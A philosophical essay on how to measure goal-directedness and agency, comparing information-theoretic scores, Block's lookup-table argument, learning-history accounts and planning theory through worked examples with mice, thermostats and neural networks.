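In a simplified version, the device explanation is that the mouse "goes right" and the agent explanation is that it "seeks cheese". Suppose the two start at equal odds and each gives a probability of 95% to the choice it predicts. While the cheese stays on the right, both predict the same choice, so even a thousand trials leave the odds unchanged. Once the cheese has moved and the mouse has had a chance to find out, each further choice of the right multiplies the odds of the device explanation by 19. Adaptation isn't a term in the formula, but in this case only a situation that calls for adaptation can produce any evidence for one explanation over the other.

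The switching mouse counts as a device if devices can remember the last trial. The goal "seeks cheese" predicts only 70% of its choices, while a rule with four rows predicts all of them. The rule saves 0.88 bits per trial in encoding the choices, so if it takes ten more bits to write down than the goal, it is the better explanation after a dozen trials.

#### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues developed a graded measure, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It works as follows:

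1. Choose a goal, in the form of a utility function U that scores outcomes.
2. For every average score that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies represent agents that pursue the goal with different degrees of competence and have no other tendencies.
3. Find the one that best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Calculate how much better its predictions are than those of a policy that picks every action with equal probability.

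For a policy π with decisions D, this gives

- MEG_U(π) = max E_π Σ_D [ log π_max(D | what the system observed) − log(1/number of options) ]

where π_max is one of the policies from step 2. Their own example is another mouse, which can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and its average log probability is −0.50. For a coin toss it is −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness, and a mouse that always goes towards the cheese gets the maximum of 0.69.

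Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and the score is zero for any goal the system can't affect. It can be higher when there are more decisions, because each one can add evidence. In experiments on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge, MacDermott and colleagues found that the score fell as they made the policy more random. It also fell as they enlarged the target area, because more policies then do well by chance. But when they had the program search for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed high, because the policy always headed for the nearest target squares and so looked like a determined pursuit of those squares in particular.

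In the original world, MEG ranks the three mice almost in reverse order of adaptation. Going right is the best policy, so the mouse with the fixed habit gets the maximum of 0.69, the same as the planning mouse. The switching mouse goes right only 70% of the time and gets 0.08. When the cheese moves to the left, the fixed mouse still scores 0.69, because reliably doing the worst thing scores as high as reliably doing the best. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make such scores negative. If the tester treats the two positions of the cheese as equally common, the fixed mouse's score falls to zero, since its choices have no relation to where the cheese is.

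The mouse's policy is the same in all these calculations; only the range of situations differs. MacDermott and colleagues list this as a limitation, noting that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different parts of the world. To separate true goals from those that fit only by coincidence, they suggest looking at how behaviour changes under interventions, which would bring back the counterfactual test.

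#### Reading goals from inside a network

Xu and Rivera propose a measure that is easier to compute. It is the ratio of how likely a policy is to turn up when someone picks a goal at random and finds a nearly optimal policy for it to how likely it is to turn up when someone picks a policy at random. One version uses sparse goals, which reward only a few situations, because pursuing them takes more foresight. Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio by training a classifier to predict which of the two methods produced a policy.

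In 10,000 small random worlds, the most useful clue was whether the policy got stuck by choosing actions that left it where it was, which random policies did more often. Xu and Rivera then trained versions of the language model LLaMA-2-7B to predict either every token in a text or only one or ten random tokens, as stand-ins for dense and sparse goals. A classifier could mostly distinguish the models by their internal activity, including on a second set of mathematics problems. But a sparse training signal is very different from a goal, and a model that learned from one token in each text may differ internally without having any more foresight than the others.

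#### Is there anything objective to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object to this whole line of work in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because a score describes how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it.

Some of their examples are weak. In one, there is no cheese in the mouse's world, so wandering at random is as good as any other policy, and they say this makes the mouse goal-directed towards cheese. But MEG subtracts the accuracy of random prediction, so it gives this mouse a score of zero. They concede this in a footnote, and reply that zero is also the highest score possible there. That is true, but it doesn't count against MEG, since nobody could learn from such a world whether a mouse wants cheese. Anything that wants cheese but can't move also scores zero, for the same reason.

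Their argument about granularity is better. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, relief from hunger, or cheese now rather than tomorrow, and each of these goals may predict its choices equally well. A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues strengthens the argument. If a system's choices affect an outcome only through an intermediate variable, and that variable accounts for the whole connection between the choices and the outcome, then the system's score for the variable is at least as high as its score for the outcome. So a mouse that goes right to get cheese will score at least as high for being in the right-hand square as for getting the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues see this as an advantage, because testers don't have to look far into the future to detect goal-directedness. But it also means that testers can't tell from the score which of the two the mouse is after.

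Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the same grid, where each can watch the other. A mouse that sees its rival walk away from the cheese has to decide whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. MEG doesn't apply directly to this case because it treats everything outside the system as fixed, and the computation required by methods from game theory grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

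They are equally doubtful about finding goals inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier couldn't identify from the weights which task a network had learned. This is a good reason for caution about raw weights, but less so about methods that use a network's activity, as Xu and Rivera did, and as Bush and colleagues did when they found the Sokoban player's plans.

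Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching systems in realistic simulations with other agents, without assuming that the systems have internal goals. This may be good advice for safety testing, but an observer would still have to decide which situations to simulate and which behaviour to record. The need for such choices doesn't by itself make the scores arbitrary. Once someone has fixed the variables, the goal and the range of situations, everyone who does the calculation gets 0.19 for the mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The choices have to be reported along with the number.

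### The mice compared

In the table below, the planning mouse reads the cheese's position from a sign. "Both sides" means the cheese is usually on the right for half the time and usually on the left for the other half, in long stretches. Persistence is Lee and McShea's measure, and plasticity is Abel and colleagues' measure, in bits per trial.

While the cheese stays on the right, the fixed habit does as well as planning on every measure, and the switching mouse comes first only on plasticity. When the cheese can be on either side, the fixed habit comes last or joint last on every measure. None of the measures distinguishes the planning mouse from one born with the rule "go to the side the sign shows", so the last row can't classify it as an agent or a device.

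| Measure | Situation | Fixed habit | Switches after failure | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | cheese stays right | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Persistence | both sides | 0 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Plasticity | cheese stays right | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Plasticity | the world that makes it largest | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Score by the ARC-AGI-3 rule | cheese stays right | 100% | 69% | 100% |
| Score by the ARC-AGI-3 rule | both sides | 59% | 69% | 100% |
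| MEG | cheese stays right | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| MEG | both sides | 0 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Agent or device | cheese stays right | either | device | either |
| Agent or device | both sides | device | device | either |

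## Whether adaptation by designers, evolution or training counts

A mouse born with the rule "go to the side the sign shows" does as well as the planning mouse on every measure, and neither succeeds by luck. The planning mouse works out where to go, while the other has a good rule because many generations of breeding eliminated worse ones. Adaptation explains the success of both, but the second mouse's adaptation happened before it existed. Measuring that mouse more carefully won't tell us whether to credit the mouse or the breeding.

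### A machine that converses from a table

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), raised this question about conversation. He was attacking the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. His argument goes like this:

1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. In principle, a huge team could list all those in which the second speaker's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
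2. A machine stores the list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin that way, picks one at random and types its next line. It then does the same for the next sentence, matching everything typed so far.
3. The machine can therefore reply sensibly to anything that anyone might type during the hour.
4. But it only matches text, and Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster".
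5. So a capacity to reply sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, which also depends on how a system produces its replies.

Most of the dispute is about step 4. In support of it, Block argues that if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation. Similarly, someone who plays two grandmasters at once can play brilliant chess by copying each one's moves against the other, but the games aren't evidence that he is clever.

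If a machine had general methods for learning and solving problems, Block would credit the machine rather than its makers with what it worked out, just as we credit people rather than their parents.

In a footnote, Block also considers a machine whose table of replies came about by cosmic accident, so nobody thought of them. He considers it just as unintelligent as the programmed machine, because it does so little processing. So the machine's lack of intelligence doesn't depend on its having programmers, although Block uses them to explain why it can seem clever.

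#### Could the table exist?

One objection is that the table is physically impossible. Block himself estimates that an hour's conversation could take 10^1500 forms, more than the number of particles in the universe. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) gets a larger number by counting everything a judge might type. Even if the judge is mostly limited to the 10,000 most common words, he estimates about 10^367 possible inputs at each turn and 10^17,500 positions in the whole table.

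Block replies that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so a counterexample only has to be conceivable. This is a good answer to someone offering a definition, but not to someone who treats conversation as evidence of intelligence, because in reality nothing that can converse sensibly for an hour on any subject does so by looking up its replies in a complete table.

One could add to the definition that an intelligent system must not need impossibly large resources. Block points out that this gives up the purely behavioural view, because it puts a condition on what happens inside the system.

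#### Where the replies come from

McDermott also asks how anyone could fill in the table. Suppose actors do it. If an actor answered the judge live, everyone would call it cheating. If a crowd of actors recorded a reply to every possible first question just before the judge asked one, the judge would still be talking to actors, but with a delay. The actors could stay two questions ahead, then three, and eventually record the whole table in advance. McDermott sees no point along the way at which the machine starts doing more than passing on what the actors thought.

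But if a program derives the table automatically from a working computer model of Aunt Bertha's mind, McDermott regards the table as an optimised version of the model and argues that we should grant it whatever intelligence we grant the model. He thinks people find the machine stupid because they look at the small program that searches the table, when they should compare a person with the whole table.

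This is less convincing than his point about the actors. Filling in the table requires determining what the model would say in every possible conversation. If the model thinks, the thinking happens while the table is being filled in. During a conversation, the machine only retrieves a few of the results and doesn't use the rest.

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees with Block that Block's machine isn't intelligent, but argues that the reason is its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. He compares it to a man who woos someone by reciting poetry that a friend whispers to him. If reciting is a different kind of behaviour from speaking for oneself, then the source of the words matters.

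### From intelligence to agency

Block extends his argument from conversation to behaviour in general. Sense organs can distinguish only a finite number of inputs in a finite time, so in principle a lookup table could control a robot that acts in every situation as an intelligent person would.

A lookup table for the mouse is small enough to build. If the sign shows p and q to two decimal places and whether the cheese is good or harmful, there are 101 × 101 × 2 = 20,402 possible signs, and someone can write the planning mouse's choice next to each. A mouse that follows this table goes wherever the planning mouse would go. As long as the sign shows every change, the table mouse also passes the counterfactual test, with the same diagram as the planning mouse.

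To apply Block's argument to agency, we would have to replace step 4 with the claim that the table mouse isn't an agent, which is much less obvious than the claim that a table is stupid. The table mouse gets cheese as often as the planner does and avoids it when it is harmful, so it does steer outcomes. But it is doubtful whether it does so through its own actions in the sense that agency requires.

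If an action is a system's own only when the system has worked out the consequences, the table mouse isn't an agent, for much the same reason that Block's machine isn't intelligent. One could instead require that the system's own experience has shaped what it does. Agency would then depend on the system's history, which Block's footnote treats as irrelevant to intelligence.

### Dretske on learning

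The philosopher Fred Dretske defended a historical view in several works, including *Machines, Plants and Animals* (1999). On his account, behaviour is action when thought governs it, and only learning can bring this about. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out three conditions for a system's behaviour to count as action:

1. The system has an internal state that correlates with some feature of its surroundings.
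2. The system learns to produce the behaviour when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

For example, a bird that pecks at red pellets and finds them tasty may learn to pick them out. A state of its visual system that correlates with red pellets comes to trigger pecking because of what happened when this bird ate them. The bird's behaviour therefore has a reason that comes from its own past.

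Dretske contrasts animals like this with the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Something inside the plant must track the season and trigger the change, but no individual plant learned to do this. A thermostat didn't learn its response either, because an engineer connected its sensor to its switch. On this account, a mouse that goes to the lit side acts for a reason if it learned to do so from reward, but not if it was born with the same rule.

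#### Inborn behaviour

Dennett objected in 1991 that it isn't clear why learning must set up the connection, since evolution or design could too. One answer is that plants and thermostats would otherwise be agents, but Butlin calls this simple and unsatisfying. It will persuade only people who are already sure that plants aren't agents. Butlin suggests that agents may need some independence from the information that went into making them. He thinks the learning requirement needs more defence, but grants it for the sake of his own argument.

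Animals make Dennett's objection more pressing. The digger wasp finally stopped her caterpillar sliding down the sandy slope. Dretske can call this an action if she worked out the solution there, but not if she inherited it. Either way, she detected the problem and dealt with it. Selection among her ancestors may explain why she had the ability, but not why she used it on the seventh attempt rather than the first.

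A defender of Dretske can reply that the sliding caterpillar was only the trigger. We also want to know why this trigger leads to this behaviour, and if the response is inborn, the answer lies entirely in the lives of other wasps. Inherited and learned behaviour do differ in this way, but it is hard to see why that should decide whether the wasp acted, since she, not her ancestors, responded to the caterpillar on the slope.

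Biologists often use "agency" in a sense that doesn't require learning. Desmond and Huneman, in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, describe it as a capacity to react to changes in the environment in goal-driven ways, which biologists attribute even to bacteria and plants. They also examine whether this agency is real or only a useful fiction.

### Butlin on learning from consequences

Butlin mainly criticizes Dretske's conditions for being too easy to meet. AlexNet, a 2012 neural network, sorts images into 1,000 categories. In training, it received the correct label after each image and adjusted its parameters. It developed patterns of activity that correlate with particular kinds of image, such as images of pandas, and learned to give the right label because of those correlations. AlexNet therefore meets all three of Dretske's conditions, although it doesn't pursue anything.

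AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which each example comes with the right answer and the network's output has no effect on the next example. In reinforcement learning, a system gets a reward that doesn't identify the best action, and its actions affect which situation it faces next. To do well, it has to learn which actions lead to situations where it can get more reward later. Butlin argues that a system is an agent only if the learning that produced its behaviour was sensitive to later consequences in this way.

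One of his examples is DQN, a program from 2015 that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. It uses Q-learning, a form of the caching that may explain habits in rats. After taking action a in situation s, it moves Q(s, a), its stored estimate of the total reward to come, in the direction of the error

- R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action there, and γ is a number that gives less weight to later rewards.

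Suppose a mouse has to cross an empty room to reach a piece of cheese worth 1. Its value estimates start at zero, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and each update removes half the error. On the first visit, the estimate for crossing the room stays at zero, but eating the cheese raises the estimate for eating to 0.5. On the second visit, the error for crossing is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so the estimate for crossing rises to 0.225, although the mouse has never found anything in the room.

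#### What the account excludes

Butlin argues that systems which only choose between slot machines are not generally agents, because their choices don't change the situation they face next. The three-square world has the same structure, since the mouse returns to the middle square after every trial. On this view, even a mouse that learned from reward to go right in that world wouldn't be an agent, but it could become one if we put an empty room in front of the cheese. This seems an odd place to draw the line. With or without the extra room, the mouse has learned to go right because that tends to get it cheese.

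He also excludes planners that use a model their programmer supplied, because he thinks they have learned nothing and have little autonomy. So on his view, the planning mouse is not an agent if it was born with its estimates of p and q, however well it reasons from them.

In their basic training, language models predict the next word of existing text, so their outputs don't affect what they read next. Butlin concludes that a model with only this training isn't an agent, even if it considers which words could follow the one it chooses, as long as it does so only to predict better. Further training by reward could change that conclusion if the model's outputs affected its later inputs during that training, as they do when a model calls tools and reads the results.

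### The thermostat and its designers

Kenton and colleagues instead consider the creation process as part of a larger system. Under their definition, a thermostat that keeps its rule when a cooling unit replaces the heater isn't an agent. But its designers would probably have designed it differently if they had known about the cooling unit, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent.

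They treat reinforcement learning the same way. Training would produce a different policy if actions had different effects, so they count the training process as an agent. The trained policy generally isn't one, because it no longer adapts to such changes once it is frozen. Exceptions include frozen networks that learn within an episode what their actions do.

Butlin disagrees about frozen policies. He thinks a system is an agent if it performs actions, and that its outputs are actions if the right kind of learning produced them. On his view, a network becomes an agent gradually during training and remains one after it stops learning, because stopping doesn't change where its outputs came from.

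#### Tools, organs and breeding

If we count adaptation by the process that created a thing, agency becomes very widespread. If nails worked differently, toolmakers would have designed a different hammer. If bodies needed blood to flow differently, natural selection would probably have produced a different heart. But Butlin uses the heart as an example of something that has a function without being an agent. The rock that blocks the pipe would also count as part of an agent if a plumber chose it for its size.

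The creation process for the hammer, the thermostat and the plumber's rock includes people, who are already agents. So the thermostat and its designers together form an agent, but we learn very little about the thermostat from this.

The creation process may also have a different goal from the thing it creates. Suppose each mouse inherits a habit of going right or left, and has offspring in proportion to the cheese it finds. When the cheese moves to the left, mice that go left find cheese on 70% of trials and mice that go right on 30%. The ratio of left-going to right-going mice then grows by a factor of 7/3 each generation. If 1% of mice go left at first, most do after six generations, though no mouse has changed its habit.

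The breeding line adapts to where the cheese is, and stops favouring either habit if the ice is so bad that p is one half. But it would also stop if cheese no longer affected the number of offspring, so under the counterfactual test its utility is offspring and cheese is only a means. A planning mouse from the same line might want cheese for its own sake. Explaining that mouse's agency by its breeding would attribute the wrong goal to it.

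### Two copies of the same network

Judging systems by their history can also lead to different verdicts on two systems that make the same choices, a drawback Butlin accepts. Suppose one network learns a game from reward, and another learns by supervised learning to copy the first network's choices. Butlin counts only the first as an agent, because the copy's training wasn't sensitive to the consequences of its choices. The table lists the verdict on this and other cases under each account. For the planner, the verdicts attributed to Dretske and to Kenton and colleagues are inferred from their definitions.

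| System | Dretske | Butlin | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | no | no | no, but yes with its designers |
| Network that learned from reward, now frozen | yes | yes | generally no, but yes with its training |
| Frozen copy that learned by imitation | yes | no | generally no |
| Planner with a model from its programmer | no | no | yes, if it can learn of changes |

Now suppose the copy has exactly the same parameters as the original. The two networks will do the same thing in every situation, and nobody could tell them apart by examining their insides. It is hard to see what we learn about either network by calling only one of them an agent.

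Philosophers discuss a more extreme case, a "swampman", an exact replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp. Butlin accepts that the swampman wouldn't be an agent at first, since he has no history of learning. But he passes the counterfactual test from the start, because if someone closed the road to the office, he would find another way there, just as the original person would.

One could avoid these results by ignoring a system's history and considering only what happens when it acts, such as whether it reasons about what to do. Butlin objects that this can't distinguish AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much reasoning before producing an output. But the objection holds only if a frozen DQN is an agent, which Kenton and colleagues would deny.

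History is still useful for predicting what a training process will produce next. If someone swaps the left and right controls and retrains both networks, the one that learns from reward can discover the swap, while the other, if it trains on the old choices, will repeat them even where they are now wrong. History can also give clues about how a network will behave in untested situations. These are reasons to treat history as evidence, but they don't show that two identical networks can differ in agency.

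### Agency at a stated timescale

Perhaps some of these disagreements would disappear if people said what period they meant. A manufacturer's range of thermostats may adapt over several years, even though a single thermostat doesn't adapt over an evening. This fits Abel and colleagues' argument that an observer has to choose a frame before judging agency.

Kenton and colleagues' test already depends on a timescale, because the tester must wait for learning to settle. This may take one trial for the mouse that switches after every failure, a few dozen for a mouse with a longer memory, and many generations for a breeding line. A tester who stops too early will conclude that a slow learner has a fixed policy.

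Naming the timescale of adaptation works well when the same system persists while it learns. Suppose a company retrains a content recommender every night on the day's clicks. Its parameters are fixed during the day, so it may keep making a bad recommendation for hours, but over a month it adjusts to how people respond. We can accurately describe it as fixed within a day and adaptive over a month, without deciding whether it is really a frozen policy or a training process.

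A longer timescale works less well for the thermostat. The one on the wall will follow the same rule in ten years as it does today. Only the design of new thermostats will change, so a longer timescale helps only if we also change which system we are talking about. The mouse and its breeding line have the same problem. Abel and colleagues include the system's boundary in the frame for this reason. They mention Niels Bohr's example of a person using a stick, which we may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing.

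An important difference between a stick in someone's hand and a thermostat is that the person is still there, feeling what the stick touches and moving it in response, whereas the thermostat's designers may no longer be involved. Block draws a similar contrast between a two-way radio, where the person who thinks up the replies hears the questions, and his machine, whose programmers never receive anything the questioner types.

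This suggests that we could include a creation process only if it still receives information about how the system's actions turn out and can still change the system, though Block doesn't propose this limit for agency. The nightly training of the recommender qualifies, and so does a manufacturer that monitors its thermostats and updates their software. Evolution qualifies for a breeding line but not for an individual mouse or heart, because natural selection can't change the individual.

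With this limit, identical networks also get the same verdict, unless someone is still training one of them. But the limit doesn't determine how to divide the credit within the larger system. If engineers notice that a thermostat is heating the wrong rooms and send it a new program, they may have done all the adapting. The limit also makes the verdict depend on arrangements outside the system. Two recommenders could have the same parameters at noon, while one company retrains its recommender every night and the other has stopped training. A tester would find no difference between them that afternoon. But if the effects of their recommendations on people changed, only the one still in training would adjust over the following weeks.

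## Where adaptation and agency come apart

Over a month, a recommender that retrains every night adapts to its users and a leather shoe adapts to its wearer, but nobody thinks the shoe is an agent. Anyone who measures agency by adaptation has to explain cases like the shoe, as well as the opposite cases, in which people get what they want by refusing to adapt.

### Adaptation without agency

Muscle grows thicker when it regularly works against a heavy load and shrinks when it isn't used. Unlike the change in the shoe, this change helps with what is likely to come next. But we wouldn't normally say that the muscle grows in order to lift more.

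The immune system adapts in a more impressive way. When a germ enters the body, the immune cells that bind best to it multiply. Some of their descendants bind even better, and those multiply in turn. The body keeps some of the successful cells, often for years, so it responds faster if the germ returns. The immune system can adapt this way to germs that none of the organism's ancestors encountered.

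Imagine a program that holds one opinion, yes or no, and always replaces it with the opinion of whoever spoke last. If it hears yes and no at random and equally often, its plasticity is one bit per conversation, the highest possible score on Abel and colleagues' measure. But the program doesn't control anything, not even its own opinion, since that always comes from the last person it met.

This program clearly fails the counterfactual test, because it would give the same answers whatever effects they had. A person who agrees with everyone in order to be liked could look the same in ordinary conversation, but she would start arguing if she noticed that people had come to prefer those who argue with them.

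The immune system is harder to judge. Immune cells multiply because they bind well to a germ, which usually helps remove it. But in dengue fever, antibodies left from an infection with one type of the virus can help another type enter cells, and the body may keep making them. The immune system adapts to which germ is present, but much less to what its response achieves. In this respect it is like the learning mouse, which follows the cheese even when the ice makes its choice pointless.

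A single immune cell can look more like an agent than the whole immune system does. The John Templeton Foundation (2023) describes a film from the late 1950s in which a white blood cell called a neutrophil chases a zigzagging bacterium and engulfs it. The foundation defines agency as the capacity to make goal-directed changes to oneself and one's environment. The chase seems to fit this definition, but muscle growth might too, if the goal can belong to the whole body.

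### The reply from the system's own goal

A defender can answer that adaptation counts only if it serves the system's own goal. The best-known way to make this precise comes from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009). They set three conditions:

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, so that its boundary doesn't depend on an observer. A living cell does this by continually producing its own parts, including its membrane.
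- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its activity.
- Normativity: the system regulates this activity by a norm of its own, so that it can succeed or fail by that norm.

They apply the conditions to five cases.

| Case | Individual? | Source of the activity? | Serves its own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell taking in water by passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if it benefits the cell | no |
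| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Interactional asymmetry is the hardest condition to define. It can't simply mean that the system supplies the energy, because a gliding bird is acting although the wind does most of the work. Statistical measures of influence don't settle it either. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it differ physically for only a split second. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look at who changes the conditions of the interaction:

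- dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
- dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
- Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations treat the system and its environment alike. In the third, the system itself changes some of the conditions, p, during some period T. The diver's leg movements take her off the solid ground, and gravity then pulls her down.

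These conditions exclude the muscle, because the body sustains it and nerves and loads drive what it does. They also exclude the program with the borrowed opinions, since it has no norm that would make any opinion a mistake. The neutrophil is a borderline case. It has its own boundary and moves itself, but catching the bacterium seems to serve the body more than the cell.

The whole immune system is an even less clear case, because Barandiaran and colleagues list it among the scales at which an organism can be autonomous. A defender could accept this and say that the immune system has a modest kind of agency. That seems reasonable, but then the immune system is neither a clear counterexample nor a clear success for the reply.

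The body as a whole might also count as the agent of its own muscle growth, which is an odd result. A person's body is an individual, and growing muscle changes how it can deal with heavy things, usually in a way that helps to maintain it. Barandiaran and colleagues also require the regulation to come from the system as a whole, not from a part that follows a fixed norm of its own. This probably excludes muscle growth, but the requirement is hard to apply because muscle growth also depends on food and hormones, and therefore on the state of the rest of the body.

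### Does the goal do the work?

*Defining Agency* uses the word "adaptively" in its full definition of an agent, but in a special sense. A change in how a system interacts with its environment is adaptive if it helps maintain some of the processes that make up the system. The system doesn't have to learn or revise anything. A living mouse with the inborn habit of going right keeps itself alive, moves itself and feeds on the cheese it finds, so it seems to meet the definition without changing its habit.

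The definition therefore gives little support to the idea that a system has more agency if it changes its policy more readily. The bacterium's swimming differs from the tremor because it serves a norm of the bacterium's own. Adaptation can also occur without serving such a norm. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system attacks the cells that make insulin, and immune cells multiply and specialise much as they would against a germ. Someone who measured only how well the immune cells adapted to their target might find no difference between the two responses, although one protects the body and the other harms it.

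A defender can rightly reply that observers learn a system's goal by seeing what it adapts to. This is how the counterfactual test shows that the planning mouse wants cheese. But this makes adaptation evidence of agency, and more evidence of agency doesn't necessarily mean more agency, just as taking a patient's temperature repeatedly can give better evidence of a fever without the fever being any higher.

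Grounding goals in self-maintenance also has a drawback, because a robot mouse that planned perfectly would fail a test of agency that a bacterium passes. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a robot usually counts as a single system only because its parts are joined together and it does something an observer finds useful. They don't restrict agency to living things, however, and they allow norms that come from a person's psychology or culture. A hunger striker can therefore be an agent even though she is starving her body, because she is maintaining a commitment. But if commitments can supply the norm, agency may sometimes depend on how well a system resists its circumstances.

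### Plans that resist reconsideration

The philosopher Michael Bratman has argued that much of human agency consists in making plans and sticking to them. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives two main reasons not to decide everything at the last moment. Deliberation takes time, so people can't do much of it when they have to act. They also need to coordinate, both with others and with their own later actions.

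His example is a plan to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Once he has the plan, he needs to work out how to get to the airport. The plan also combines with his other plans to rule out some options, since he can't take the afternoon limousine if he is meeting a friend then. His wife can arrange to meet him when he lands. None of this would work if, every few hours, he reconsidered when to fly.

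Plans can be changed, however. Suppose someone has decided to go to the theatre instead of a concert, and finds that the theatre tickets cost more than she expected. If she reconsidered, she might now prefer the concert, but reconsidering takes time and might upset other arrangements. If the concert would be better by 5 units and reconsidering would leave her 8 units worse off, she does better to go to the theatre, even though she would choose the concert if she compared the two again.

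She can't make this calculation every time something changes, because doing it is itself a kind of deliberation. Bratman says that people rely on habits of reconsidering or not reconsidering, and he judges these habits by their long-term effects. Following a habit that is good enough overall can be reasonable even when reconsidering would have led to a better result.

He makes an exception for cases where it is obvious to someone that she would do better to drop the plan, even allowing for the trouble of reconsidering. She should then reconsider, unless she has a special reason to distrust her judgement. Without this exception, his view would be open to an objection that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart made to rule-based ethics. Smart thought it was superstitious to follow a rule for the sake of its good effects when breaking it would clearly have better ones.

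#### Stubborn and cautious agents

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned these ideas into a design for an artificial agent whose plans limit how much further reasoning it has to do. The agent ignores options that conflict with its plans, but a check that takes little computation can let an unusually promising option through.

Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* describes later experiments in Tileworld, a grid where an agent earns points by filling holes while new holes keep appearing. In a simplified version, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared "cautious" agents, which reconsidered at every clock tick, with stubborn agents, which reconsidered only after finishing what they were doing. The stubborn agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time deliberating, while the cautious agents did better when it changed very fast.

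Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette had used a threshold instead of a clock. Their agent reconsidered its current target if another hole was worth at least a set number of points more. Cariani thinks this is closer to what a good agent should do, but too specific to the game. He proposes that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option is valuable enough in a respect the agent can check with almost no effort.

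A defender of adaptation can reasonably reply that a planner with a threshold still adapts, but only to changes that are large enough to matter. Ignoring small changes saves time, which the planner can use to achieve more of its goals. This explains the theatre tickets and the Tileworld results, but not cases in which someone benefits from sticking to a plan that she can clearly see is no longer worth carrying out.

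### Resolute choice

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka described such a case. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin will make her sick but won't do lasting harm. She gets the money in the morning and keeps it whether or not she drinks the toxin that afternoon. In a version by Edward McClennen, a machine also checks at midnight that she can carry out the intention.

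Once the afternoon comes, drinking can only make her sick. If she is the sort of person who will see this and not drink, the machine will detect it and she won't get the money. McClennen recommends being a "resolute chooser", who plans to drink because of the benefits of being able to keep to the plan, and then drinks. He sees the problem as one of coordination between a person's earlier and later selves.

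Bratman disagrees. By the afternoon the money is either in the bank or not, and drinking is obviously worse than not drinking, so his exception applies. He reads McClennen as asking a person to accept a policy for its effects while ignoring the effects of the act in front of her. But he thinks the designer of an artificial agent might be right to choose a resolute policy, because the designer only has to choose the policy that works best overall and doesn't have to justify each act to the agent.

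This case is a problem for adaptation as a measure of agency whether or not drinking is rational. Suppose she would pay 1,000 dollars to avoid the sickness. A resolute chooser ends up the equivalent of 999,000 dollars better off, while someone who adjusts to her situation in the afternoon gets nothing. Her readiness to adapt prevents an outcome she could otherwise have brought about.

### The player who cannot respond

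Inflexibility can also be an advantage because others respond to it. In a game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Two mice can face the same kind of choice when they meet in a narrow tunnel with a piece of cheese between them. Each can push on or give way. In each cell, the first number is for the mouse whose choices label the rows.

| | Other gives way | Other pushes on |
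|---|---|---|
| Gives way | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
| Pushes on | 1, 0 | −5, −5 |

It is best for a mouse to push on and take all the cheese if the other gives way, but to give way and avoid a fight if the other pushes on. When two planning mice meet and neither can commit itself, the balanced solution is for each to push on with probability 1/11. Each then averages about 0.45.

Now suppose one of the mice was born with the habit of pushing on and can't do anything else. If the planning mouse knows this, it gives way and gets 0, while the mouse that can't respond gets 1.

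This advantage lasts only while such mice are rare, because two of them always fight when they meet. If a fraction h of mice have the habit and everyone can recognise them, a mouse with the habit averages (1 − h) − 5h, while a planner averages 0.45(1 − h). The habit does better only if h is below about 10%.

The game shows that control over an outcome can increase as responsiveness to circumstances decreases. It doesn't show that the mouse with the habit has more agency, because a stone rolling down the tunnel would produce the same outcome, since any sensible mouse would get out of its way.

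#### Adaptation at a higher level

Another mouse works out that it would gain by being unable to give way, so it blocks the tunnel behind it where its rival can see. It is then as inflexible as the mouse with the inborn habit. But it wouldn't have blocked the tunnel if its rival had been blind. Nor would it have done so if its rival had been unable to give way, because it would lose 5 by blocking the tunnel and nothing by leaving it open.

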